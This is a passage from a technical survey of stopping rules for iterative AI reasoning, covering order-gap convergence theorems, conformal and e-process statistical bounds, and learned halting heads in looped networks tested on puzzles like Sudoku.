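- A new item moves the fixed point by $\sigma$ on average at most, and never by more than $M$.
- Within some radius of the fixed point, the average gap is at least $\mu$ times the distance to it.

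The last assumption, called order-gap sensitivity, is what allows a small gap to imply a small distance. The other direction doesn't need it. Whenever the average gap is large, the state must be at least

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_e[\Omega(\theta; e)] - (1+\rho)\sigma}{2\rho L}$$

away from the fixed point. A large gap is therefore better evidence for continuing than a small gap is for stopping.

If new evidence never disturbs the fixed point ($\sigma = 0$), the rule stops within a number of rounds that can be calculated in advance. With a starting distance of 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.025$ and a window of two, it stops by round 43. The state is then within $\varepsilon/\mu$ of the fixed point (0.5 if $\mu = 0.05$), provided the threshold is small enough for the sensitivity assumption to apply. The rule in this theorem uses the average gap over all the evidence the system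 might have received, whereas a running system can measure the gap for only one item per round.

The second theorem covers the rule that a system could actually run, and allows evidence to disturb the fixed point. Even a settled state then has a nonzero gap. The theorem requires a threshold above the noise floor, which is

$$\varepsilon_\star = (1+\rho)M + \frac{2\gamma\rho M}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term comes from new items disturbing the fixed point, and the second from the resulting drift of the state. With $L = 1$ and $M = 0.01$, the floor is 0.025 if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.181 if $\rho$ is 0.9. A language model also adds noise because it may word the same consolidation differently each time, so the two orders can differ even if the document contains nothing new.

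The theorem also requires a long window:

$$w \ge \frac{8K^2}{(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\star)^2}\log\frac{2T_0}{\delta},$$

where $K$ is the largest gap the assumptions allow, $T_0$ is the latest stopping round and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. Take the easier case of $\rho = 0.5$, with a starting distance of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$. A threshold of 0.125 requires a window of about 10,900 rounds. Even a threshold of 0.525, about half the largest possible gap, requires about 320. ReAct and IRCoT, by comparison, stop after at most seven or eight steps. A short window might work perfectly well in practice, and the companion paper expects that sharper bounds are possible, but the guarantee as proved does not cover runs of that length.

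Another theorem extends these results to systems, such as search agents, whose next piece of evidence depends on their current state. The assumed limits on disturbance must then hold in every state the system might reach.

When the evidence is noisy, the state also settles away from the fixed point of consolidation. The companion paper works through a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The consolidation step pulls each estimated average towards a prior guess, so the estimates settle between that guess and the true average. The bias grows with the strength of the pull, and waiting longer for the state to settle does not remove it.

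### Errors that the gap cannot detect

The companion paper's clearest example of a blind spot comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In actor-critic, a standard design, the actor holds the policy, which determines the system's actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. New experience updates the critic, and consolidation then uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy.

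Near equilibrium, expansion does not change the policy, and a policy error does not affect the critic in the baseline consolidation step. If only the policy is wrong, both orders give the same result to a first approximation, and $\Sigma_e$ maps the error to zero. The order-gap can therefore vanish while the system is still choosing the wrong actions.

The proposed repair makes consolidation adjust the critic towards values consistent with the current policy. Policy errors then affect the critic, and the order matters again if the two parts of the system satisfy certain rank conditions. The added sensitivity is proportional to the strength of this adjustment, so with a very weak adjustment the order-gap barely detects policy errors. A search agent could have a similar problem if documents changed only its claims, and consolidation changed its search plan but the plan never affected how it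 handled claims.

### The published example, and the same evidence in another order

Guha and colleagues illustrate the rule with a state of two numbers, confidence $c$ and remaining uncertainty $u$. An item of relevance $\alpha$ raises confidence, and consolidation lowers uncertainty:

$$P_e(c,u) = (c + \alpha(1-c),\; u), \qquad Q(c,u) = (c,\; \rho(1-c)u).$$

Both orders give the same confidence, so the whole gap is in the second number:

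$$\Omega = \rho\,\alpha\,(1-c)\,u.$$

In the example, $\rho = 0.9$, and the reasoner starts with a confidence of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.80. Five items arrive, of which only the second and third are pertinent. The first item gives a gap of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.029. With a threshold of 0.025 and a window of two, the rule stops after round 4 at a confidence of 0.718. A fifth round would have raised confidence only to 0.732, so the rule saves one round with little loss of confidence.

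The result depends heavily on the order in which the items arrive. The right-hand half of the table shows the effect of moving one of the three tangential items forward, so that the first two items both have a relevance of 0.05. Bold marks the round in which the rule stops, and the later rows show what would have happened if it had continued.

| Round | Relevance (published) | Confidence | Average gap | Relevance (reordered) | Confidence | Average gap |
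|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.240 | – | 0.05 | 0.240 | – |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.506 | 0.080 | 0.05 | **0.278** | **0.024** |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.704 | 0.087 | 0.35 | 0.531 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.05 | **0.718** | **0.022** | 0.40 | 0.718 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.732 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.732 | 0.013 |

The rule now stops prematurely after round 2, at a confidence of 0.278, before either pertinent item has arrived. The first crossing decides the outcome here, since the average gap would have doubled in the next round.

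The rule stops too early in most orders, not only this one. The five items can arrive in 20 distinguishable orders. In 12 of them, the rule stops with at least one pertinent item still to come, and in six of those 12, both are still to come. A longer window or a lower threshold would prevent some of these early stops but would also lose much of the saving.

The change in state from one round to the next would have been a safer stopping signal here than the order-gap. In the first two rounds of the reordered run, the state moves by about 0.26 and 0.20, roughly ten times the gap, mostly because uncertainty is falling. Applying the same threshold to these changes would not have stopped the run, though a fair comparison would tune each threshold separately.

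A more basic problem with the formula is that consolidation lowers uncertainty even when the system has learned nothing. After ten rounds of completely irrelevant documents, confidence is still 0.20, but uncertainty has fallen from 0.80 to 0.03. If a highly relevant item ($\alpha = 0.40$) then arrived, confidence would rise to 0.52, but the gap would be only 0.009, well below the threshold.

### What the coverage check adds

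Guha and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They point out that if the two relevant items could never arrive, the gap would stay near zero throughout even though the state had not converged on the answer. They address this with a coverage check on the graph's open questions.

For each open question $q$, let $S^{(q)}$ be the graph as it would look with that question resolved. The direction of the change is

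$$v_q = \varphi(S^{(q)}) - \varphi(S).$$

The check requires at least one item that the system might encounter for which $\Sigma_e v_q \ne 0$. On the graph, such an item is connected to the question by support or requirement edges. If the film agent were searching an archive with no page on *The Night of Tricks*, its open question about that film would fail the check, and the agent would have reason to change its source of evidence instead of trusting the small gap.

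Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Guha and colleagues note that each question can pass on its own while some combination of them still produces no gap. The check also tests only whether a pertinent item could arrive. In the reordered example, both pertinent items are still in the queue, so the evidence passes the check, but the rule still stops after round 2.

The check is also hard to apply in practice. An agent searching the web does not know in advance which documents it might find, so it has to estimate what the check is meant to determine. The check also covers only questions already recorded in the graph. If the film agent never recorded that it needed the second date, the check would not detect that the date was missing.

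A stricter rule could prevent an agent from stopping while any important question remained open. This would fix the reordered film search, but it can make an agent slow to answer. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes SLEUTH, an agent that writes out its working memory, including the quality of its evidence, on every turn. This structure substantially improved results without further training. However, experiments with a prompt that nudged the agent to answer exposed what the paper calls a "certainty trap", in which representing uncertainty more fully makes it harder for an agent to commit to an answer within a limited number of steps. The nudge depends only on time, so this approach still uses a budget to make the agent commit.

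### How well the assumptions fit a search agent

Most of the argument depends on the assumption of contraction, which the published example violates. In that example, consolidation leaves confidence unchanged, so two states with different confidences never converge. Once uncertainty is zero, every level of confidence is a fixed point. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this and present the example only as an illustration of the calculation. Confidence in the example can also only rise, so it cannot represent a misleading document or a correct answer spoiled by stopping too late.

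The assumption is hard to reconcile with what consolidation is supposed to do. If consolidation alone is a contraction towards $\theta^*$, a system that consolidated repeatedly would reach $\theta^*$ without reading anything. For recursive language models, the companion paper takes $\theta^*$ to be the state corresponding to the full document. A system can't work out the contents of unread pages by reorganising its notes, so for a real agent the fixed point of consolidation must depend on what it has already read. The noisy version of the theory partly avoids this problem by letting evidence determine where the state settles. But it treats the effect of each new item as a disturbance, and large disturbances raise the noise floor.

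Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems do not show that the order-gap is a better stopping criterion than the change in state between rounds. In the noiseless case, each full round contracts by a factor of $\gamma$, so the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the last change. That bound requires neither the sensitivity constant $\mu$ nor the second ordering. The order-gap might still do better for a graph that keeps accumulating harmless claims, but that needs to be tested empirically.

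Guha and colleagues also suggest that repeated tool calls and loops correspond to a large order-gap that these agents cannot detect. This seems to conflict with their stopping rule, which assumes that processing the same text again leaves the state unchanged. On that assumption, a repeated call that returns the same result produces a gap of zero. The rule might usefully end such a loop, but it would treat the agent as settled even though the agent could still be missing the fact it needs.

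Neither paper reports an experiment. The longer one makes four predictions about recursive language models. On tasks where a model converges to a correct answer, the gap should shrink roughly geometrically. Stopping by the gap should match or beat a fixed schedule without using more compute, and it should match a classifier trained to decide when to halt. Consolidating when the accumulated gap is large should be more efficient than consolidating after every piece of text. The longer paper refers readers to a companion paper for the results, while the shorter one lists a comparison with budgets and confidence thresholds as future work. No such test appears to have been published by early December 2026.

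*GraphEvoResearcher* (2026), a related system, builds an explicit graph of a language model's reasoning and includes two structural stopping rules, one for graph convergence and one for a plateau in a score of the graph's quality, but its main results test neither. Those runs stopped once the model had given an answer at a depth of at least two, with a maximum depth of four. All 150 evaluations, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of mixed reasoning tasks, stopped at depth two because the prompt made the model state its conclusion in the first step. The graphs averaged about five nodes, and *GraphEvoResearcher* warns against reading the results as a test of convergence.

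## Stopping rules with statistical error bounds

The order-gap theorems depend on how the state changes from round to round, which is hard to establish for a language model. Statistical methods can use almost any stopping signal, treat the system that produces it as a black box, and limit how often the stopping rule makes one specified kind of mistake. The limit has to hold over a whole run, because even a small chance of error at each check adds up over repeated checks.

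### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and researchers test for a difference at the 5% level, so that a single test would wrongly find one 5% of the time. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false finding if they repeat the test as patients accumulate:

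| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false finding | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% |

Testing accumulating data repeatedly at a fixed significance level, with no limit on the number of tests, is certain to produce a false finding eventually. Consecutive tests in a trial share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly than with independent tests, where it reaches 23% after only five tests at the 5% level. The statistician Frank Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion", as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

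A model that checks its confidence after every paragraph of reasoning has the same problem. One crude remedy is to make each check stricter. The Šidák correction, for instance, keeps the overall error rate at 5% over 20 checks by allowing each check only 0.26%. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for one of their rules in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. They point out that it assumes independent checks and a known maximum number of them, but reasoning runs satisfy neither condition.

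### Calibrating on whole runs

A better remedy is to calibrate the threshold on whole runs instead of individual checks. A signal crosses a threshold during a run if and only if its highest value in that run exceeds the threshold. So Xie and colleagues record the highest value in each of a set of held-out runs and set the threshold near the top of those values.

With 99 held-out runs and a 5% error level, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 peaks. If the new run comes from the same source, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 peaks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, however many checks the run contains. This is a form of conformal prediction. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means the new run must be statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones.

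Xie and colleagues use the method to halt reasoning on questions that don't provide enough information to answer them. Their signal is the density of phrases such as "impossible to determine", and they calibrate it on answerable questions only. The guarantee limits how often the rule halts an answerable question, but not how often it misses an unanswerable one.

The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher false-alarm rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee for agents. The false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set. Setting both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.05 requires at least 59 successful runs for calibration.

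*CURA* (2026) tests this kind of guarantee on agents that operate a computer, splitting 290 successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. The target false-alarm rate was 10%. The rate on the test runs averaged 5.6% and exceeded the target in 4.5% of the splits, within the 5% that the method tolerates. The alarm caught only 41% of failures.

### Learn then Test

The same approach can limit wrong answers directly. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts from a list of candidate thresholds. It tests the hypothesis that each threshold's true error rate exceeds $\alpha$, and keeps the thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis using held-out data. With a correction for the number of candidates, all the kept thresholds have error rates of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The held-out examples must be independent draws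 from the same distribution as the new ones, but the error rate need not fall steadily as the threshold rises.

Each held-out run gives a single result for a stopping rule: whether the answer was right when the rule would have stopped.

Suppose there are 50 such runs, and the aim is to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 10%. A threshold with one error in 50 passes, because a true rate of 10% would produce one error or none only 3.4% of the time. A threshold with two errors fails, because a true rate of 10% would produce two or fewer 11% of the time. If there are 20 candidates and each is tested at a twentieth of the 5% level to correct for multiple testing, even a threshold with no errors fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the need for this correction by testing the candidates in a fixed order, for example from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. But 50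 runs are too few to certify a 5% error rate in any order, since a threshold with a true rate of 5% would make no errors in 7.7% of such samples.

### Conformal Thinking

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to models that write a long text trace before answering. It uses two confidence thresholds. The system stops and gives its current answer if confidence reaches the upper threshold, and gives up if confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the run uses up its tokens, so the run needs higher confidence to continue the longer it goes on.

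The user chooses a tolerated risk $\epsilon$, and held-out runs determine a threshold $\hat\lambda$ for which

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The meaning of this guarantee depends on how the risk $R$ is defined. For the upper threshold, $R$ is the share of all questions on which the system stops early with a wrong answer, so a target of 5% permits a rule that stops early on 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong. For the lower threshold, the loss on each abandoned question is the share of the remaining steps, counting the current one, at which the answer would have been right. If the system gives up with 20 steps left on a question that the model would have solved only at the last step, the loss is only 0.05. The system can therefore have a low risk and still often abandon questions it could have solved.

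Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They split the problems at random 40 times and calibrated the threshold on 50 problems each time. When they chose a threshold that met the risk target on those 50 problems, the risk on new problems met the target on average but exceeded it in many splits. Adding a margin for the small sample kept the risk on new problems below the target.

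The two thresholds save tokens on different questions. When three-quarters of the questions were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many runs never reached high confidence, and adding the lower threshold cut token use while keeping accuracy similar.

The guarantee assumes that risk changes in one direction as each threshold moves, and that adding the lower threshold does not raise the upper one's risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that verifying either assumption would require large samples, for which the correction matters least.

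### Searching over several turns

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal prediction to systems that bring in new evidence, including ReAct agents. Its method, MiCP, samples 15 answers after each turn and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when the answers agree strongly enough, or after three turns. It then returns a set of answers rather than one, and adds the label "Can't Answer" if the run reached the last turn.

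Each turn gets a share of the total error budget. The chance of an error anywhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each turn, so the total stays within the budget even when the checks are not independent. Zhou and colleagues used 300 questions to choose the shares, another 300 for calibration and 300 more for testing.

The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set contains the correct answer if the model sampled it in any turn, and "Can't Answer" if it never did. This assumes exchangeable questions and holds on average over them, so the failure rate could be higher for a particular type of question. The proof also does not seem to cover stopping before the turn in which the correct answer would have first appeared. In experiments on five question sets, coverage was at or above the target in nearly all settings.

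The reduction in turns varied widely. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average number of turns fell from 3 to 1.78 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions built from templates, and to 2.52 for a ReAct agent on HotpotQA. It did not fall with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. The answer sets were often too large to be useful. Qwen3.5-9B's sets averaged 43 answers on MuSiQue, a harder benchmark of multi-step questions, although GPT-4o-mini's averaged about two on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

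*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a method that submits either one answer or none. It uses the word probabilities from one run to bound the rate of wrong submissions under a fixed budget.

### When the questions change

None of these guarantees hold if new questions differ from the calibration questions, though the error rate does not always rise. Wang and colleagues calibrated and tested on different subjects, mathematics and graduate-level science, and the risk still stayed below the target. Calibrating on short runs and testing on long ones caused problems, mainly for the lower threshold, because its schedule depends on the length of the run. In another system, the precision of a search agent's stopping controller fell from 0.91 on validation questions to 0.62 on test questions.

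A transferred threshold can also be too cautious. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) calibrated the *Conformal Thinking* rule for one model on AIME and applied it to other models and question sets. Fifty calibration runs often yielded no usable threshold for strict risk targets, and the transferred threshold used more tokens than necessary for looser ones.

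### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Lee and colleagues avoid calibration by using an e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid at every stopping time. Ramdas and colleagues explain the idea through gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so the gambler's expected wealth is at most one unit whenever they stop. Accumulating much more than that is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

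Ville's inequality turns this into an error bound. If $E_t$ is the wealth after round $t$ and the hypothesis is true, then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t E_t \ge 1/\alpha\Big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose that wealth reached 20 in more than 5% of runs. A gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would then have more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible. The bound covers the whole run, so the system can check any number of times. The likelihood ratio in Wald's sequential test is one example of an e-process, but others need only a loose hypothesis, such as one about the sign of an average.

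### The commit stream and the abstain stream

Lee and colleagues divide a model's reasoning into chunks, roughly paragraphs, and extract a forced answer after each. Their best signal, stability, counts how many chunks in a row have produced the same answer, up to eight, and divides by eight. They smooth the result and run two bets on it, each with wealth

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\varphi_i),$$

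where $\varphi_i$ is the evidence from chunk $i$, between −1 and 1, and $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of wealth at stake.

- In the **commit stream**, $\varphi_i$ is the amount by which the signal exceeds its own slow-moving average. If this wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ first, the system gives its current answer.
- In the **abstain stream**, $\varphi_i$ is 1 if the signal has just fallen, −1 if it has risen and 0 if it is unchanged. If this wealth reaches its limit first, the system gives up.

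If neither stream reaches its limit, the model reasons to the end. The rule sets each bet using only earlier chunks, because Ville's inequality would fail if a bet could depend on its own outcome. It never bets more than half the wealth.

At an error level of 0.05, the system stops when wealth reaches 20. If the bet is always one half and each increment is 0.8, every chunk multiplies wealth by 1.4, and the system stops after 9 chunks ($1.4^9 = 20.7$). If each increment is 0.4, the multiplier is 1.2 and stopping takes 17 chunks ($1.2^{17} = 22.2$). A single increment of −0.8 would multiply wealth by 0.6, and recovering would take two chunks at 0.8. Lee and colleagues' adaptive bet starts at zero, which delays both stops by one chunk. Real increments also shrink as the slow average catches up with the signal.

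Lee and colleagues compared their rule with *Conformal Thinking* on 12 combinations of three models and four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy when each rule could use at most half the tokens of a full run, counting tokens spent on extracting forced answers. Running every problem to full length gave an average accuracy of 0.726.

| Rule | Signal | Commit or abstain | Commit only |
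|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | Stability | **0.574** | **0.567** |
| E-process | Entropy of the answer's first token | 0.444 | – |
| Calibrated | Entropy of the answer's first token | 0.441 | 0.545 |
| Calibrated | Stability | 0.415 | 0.538 |
| Calibrated | Confidence | 0.357 | 0.408 |

The e-process beat the best calibrated rule by 13 percentage points when both could abstain and by two points when they could not. Most of the 13-point gap comes from the calibrated rule's lower threshold, which reduced its accuracy from 0.545 to 0.441. Wang and colleagues had found that the lower threshold adds little when most problems are solvable, as they are in these sets. The e-process also depended heavily on the stability signal, because entropy and confidence tend to level off once a run is on track and then stop producing evidence.

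### What the e-process bounds

In Ville's inequality, a false alarm is a threshold crossing that occurs when the hypothesis is true. For the commit stream, the hypothesis is that the signal does not tend to rise above its slow average. If a model settles on a wrong answer, stability rises, so the hypothesis is false and the wealth grows as intended. The bound does not apply to that error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the signal and not the answer, and they recommend an additional calibration step when wrong answers must be strictly limited.

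They also measured how often the commit stream stopped with a wrong answer when the full run would have ended with a right one. At $\alpha = 0.1$, these premature stops made up 26% of all runs on average, and between 16% and 41% for individual combinations. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the average was 13%. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the rule safer, but $\alpha$ is not an error rate for answers.

The hypothesis is also usually false in practice, because stability tends to rise as a run proceeds. Lee and colleagues give a weaker bound for this case, $\alpha c$, where $c$ is an upper limit on the expected final wealth. Their estimates of $c$ for the commit stream range from 158 to 1,118, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is at least 15.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Making $\alpha$ small enough to bring the bound down to 5% would not help much, because it limits the chance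 of any early commitment, whether right or wrong.

Sadhuka and colleagues bet against a more useful hypothesis, that the agent's final output will be correct, so a false alarm means abandoning a run that would have succeeded. But the best bets depend on how a verifier's scores differ between successful and failed runs, which the system has to estimate from labelled examples. Because those estimates are imperfect, Sadhuka and colleagues also calibrate the threshold on held-out successful runs, so the method again depends on new tasks resembling old ones. On one dataset, the method kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

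*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly edit their own prompts or instructions and test each edit on a fixed set of labelled validation tasks. Its stopping rule uses bets against the hypothesis that the next edit will raise validation accuracy by at least one percentage point on average. A new bet starts every round so that early gains do not hide a later stall, and the system stops when the value of any bet reaches $1/\delta$.

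Running so many bets weakens the guarantee. If edits remain worthwhile, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ rounds, or 20 at the paper's setting, so false alarms can still occur within a 40-round budget. In one experiment on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the rule stopped at round 4 of 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on unseen questions, against 82.00% for the full run, and the stopped run used 91.6% fewer tokens. Returning an earlier version also gives some protection when the rule stops late, because the last edits may fit the validation tasks without improving performance elsewhere.

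## Neural networks trained to decide when to halt

Researchers can train a neural network and its stopping signal together instead of adding a stopping rule afterwards. They mostly do this with looped networks, which pass a hidden vector through the same layers several times to add computation without adding parameters. After each pass, a small trained layer called the halting head computes the probability of stopping there from the vector.

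In this setting, researchers can train the same network twice on the same data, change only the halting objective, and attribute any difference in stopping to that change. Such experiments would be hard to run on a search agent. But the setting is narrow because most of the loops are short and every pass is a consolidation step, with no new evidence arriving between passes.

### Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet

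Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network make several passes over each input before producing an output. After pass $n$, the halting head outputs a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first pass where the running total reaches a threshold:

$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1-\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. The output is a weighted average over all $N$ passes. Each pass before the last has weight $h_i$, and the last has the remainder, $R = 1 - \sum_{i<N} h_i$. Averaging makes the head trainable by gradient descent, because a small change in $h_i$ produces a small change in the output.

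Without a penalty, such a network tends to keep going for as long as it can. Training therefore minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \tau\,(N + R),$$

where $\tau$ is the price of a pass. The formula includes $R$ because $N$ changes only in whole steps and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Graves found that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to $\tau$ and that there was no obvious way to choose it.

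One of his test tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones contains an odd number of ones. Networks limited to a single pass were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. Adaptive passes did not greatly improve accuracy on ordinary text, although the network used more of them at hard-to-predict points such as the spaces between words.

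Graves also tried penalising the expected number of passes instead of the actual number, but the network learned to keep the expected number low however long it ran. The head put nearly all the stopping probability on the first pass, just short of the threshold, then output zero until a later pass, where the network stopped. The network also learned to make the last pass's vectors much larger, so that they dominated the average despite their small weight.

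*PonderNet* (2021) gives the head's output a different meaning. Here $\lambda_t$ is the chance of stopping at pass $t$ if the network is still running, so the probability of stopping exactly there is

$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{u<t} (1-\lambda_u),$$

and the last allowed pass takes whatever probability is left. PonderNet also scores each pass separately instead of scoring an average. If $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss at pass $t$, training minimises

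$$\sum_t p_t\,\ell_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G).$$

The prior $p_G$ is a fixed distribution that gives earlier stops higher probability, and the KL term measures how far the head's probabilities are from it. The weight $\beta$ has roughly the same role as $\tau$ in Adaptive Computation Time.

A separate exit rule has to turn these probabilities into a stop. PonderNet draws the stopping pass at random from them. The more usual rule is a threshold on the cumulative probability:

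$$d_\alpha = \min\Big\{t : \sum_{s \le t} p_s \ge \alpha\Big\}.$$

Suppose a network can make four passes, and the head produces the following probabilities.

| Pass | Chance of stopping if still running | Probability of stopping here | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The expected number of passes is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.0. But a rule that stops once the cumulative probability reaches 90% runs all four passes, because the total is only 0.8 after the third. A 50% threshold would stop after the first pass. The 90% rule runs to the end whenever the last pass holds more than 10% of the probability, even if the expected number of passes is low.

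The cumulative total also can't fall, unlike a confidence signal. If the head gives a high stopping probability in pass 1 and a very low one in pass 2, the low value slows the total's growth but doesn't remove what pass 1 added.

### Halting heads that predict correctness

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a small network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku in up to 16 steps. Each step runs the network several times and proposes a complete solution. The first output of the network's halting head estimates whether the current solution is exactly right, and the second estimates the value of continuing. The second output's training target is the larger of the two outputs at the next step. This is a learned version of backward induction from optimal stopping theory, with no penalty for taking another step. Training moves on to a new puzzle once the first output exceeds the second.

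Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the second output from the Tiny Recursive Model because computing its target requires running the network a second time in every training step. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult puzzles, was 87.4% without the second output and 86.1% with it. The remaining output estimates whether the answer is correct, and training on a puzzle ends when the estimate passes 0.5.

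Halting here is meant to save training time. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, describe a training batch as a fixed number of slots, each holding one puzzle. When the network halts on a puzzle, a new one takes its slot. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model averaged fewer than two steps per Sudoku during training, so it trained on far more puzzles than it would have if each had taken all 16 steps.

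At test time, both models switch the halting head off and run all 16 steps to maximise accuracy, so a fixed budget determines when they stop. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the model may continue long after it has solved a puzzle, and experiments with using the head at test time too, stopping either when the head's first output passes a threshold or when that output's lead over the second does. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* itself reports that adaptive halting roughly matched the accuracy of a fixed number of steps while using substantially fewer on average.

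The unused head is accurate at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, tested it on 1,000 test Sudokus, of which the Tiny Recursive Model solved 859. The head accepted all 859 correct grids and rejected 140 of the 141 wrong ones. On 308 puzzles of five types from Pencil Puzzle Bench, it accepted every correct solution and rejected 84 of the 96 wrong ones.

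A search agent is unlikely to get a signal this good. A Sudoku contains everything needed to check a proposed solution, so a wrong grid always breaks a visible rule. In the two-film question, however, nothing in the agent's state contradicts the answer *The Genealogy* until the agent retrieves the second date.

*Speed is Confidence* (2026) runs several models on the same puzzle and uses halting time to choose between them, taking the answer of whichever halts first. Glass and colleagues report that this reaches 97% on Sudoku-Extreme.

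### Running longer or starting again

The 16-step budget is too short for many Sudokus. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two trained versions of the Tiny Recursive Model for 512 steps on 1,000 hard puzzles, without retraining. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the first version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the second. The first version later solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved by step 16, typically around step 62.

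Continuing after a solution wasted computation but did almost no harm to the answers. Of the 875 puzzles that the first version solved, 859 stayed solved throughout. The answers to the other 16 changed temporarily but were correct again by step 512.

Krishna and colleagues also measured how much the hidden state moved at each step, relative to its size. The part of the state that encodes the answer changed by about 24% in the step before a late solution and by 88% in the step that produced it. Movement then fell by more than a factor of ten. In runs that never solved their puzzle, the state kept moving. A rule that stopped when the state settled would therefore probably work well here, though they did not test one.

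Movement is much less informative about whether continuing is worthwhile. At step 16, it was about the same on puzzles the model would later solve as on those it would never solve. The dataset's difficulty ratings did not separate the two groups either. A system could use movement to detect that it had not finished, but not to predict whether another 500 steps would help. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) also finds only a modest link between halting time and difficulty. Across 42,023 Sudokus, the correlation between halting time and the number of times a conventional solver had to backtrack was 0.37 for one looped model and 0.20 for another.

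Even the settled states violated the contraction assumption behind the order-gap theorems. Small changes along the network's own path usually shrank, but every state that Krishna and colleagues examined had some other direction in which a small change would have grown.

Extra steps help much less on other puzzles. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) compared one long run with many short ones on 49 puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench. To make the short runs differ, they added random noise to the hidden state at every step. They then used the halting head to pick the best answer.

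| Method | Total steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 16 steps | 16 | 62.6% |
| One run of 48 steps | 48 | 66.0% |
| One run of 1,600 steps | 1,600 | 69.4% |
| 100 noisy runs of 16 steps | 1,600 | 89.8% |

With only 49 puzzles, each is worth about two percentage points, but the last two rows differ by about ten puzzles. Sghaier and colleagues attribute many of the failures to regions of the hidden space that the network cannot escape by repeating the same update. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) build the randomness into training and choose between parallel runs by majority vote, which also improves accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

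Illouz compared continuing and restarting more directly. After a normal run, the system retries only the puzzles that the halting head rejects, and it stops at the first answer the head accepts. Each retry takes 16 steps. After 16 retries that continued the failed run, the model solved 74% of the puzzles it had initially failed on Sudoku-Extreme, but only 16% on Pencil Puzzle Bench. Restarting with a random proposed answer raised these figures to 88% and 40%.

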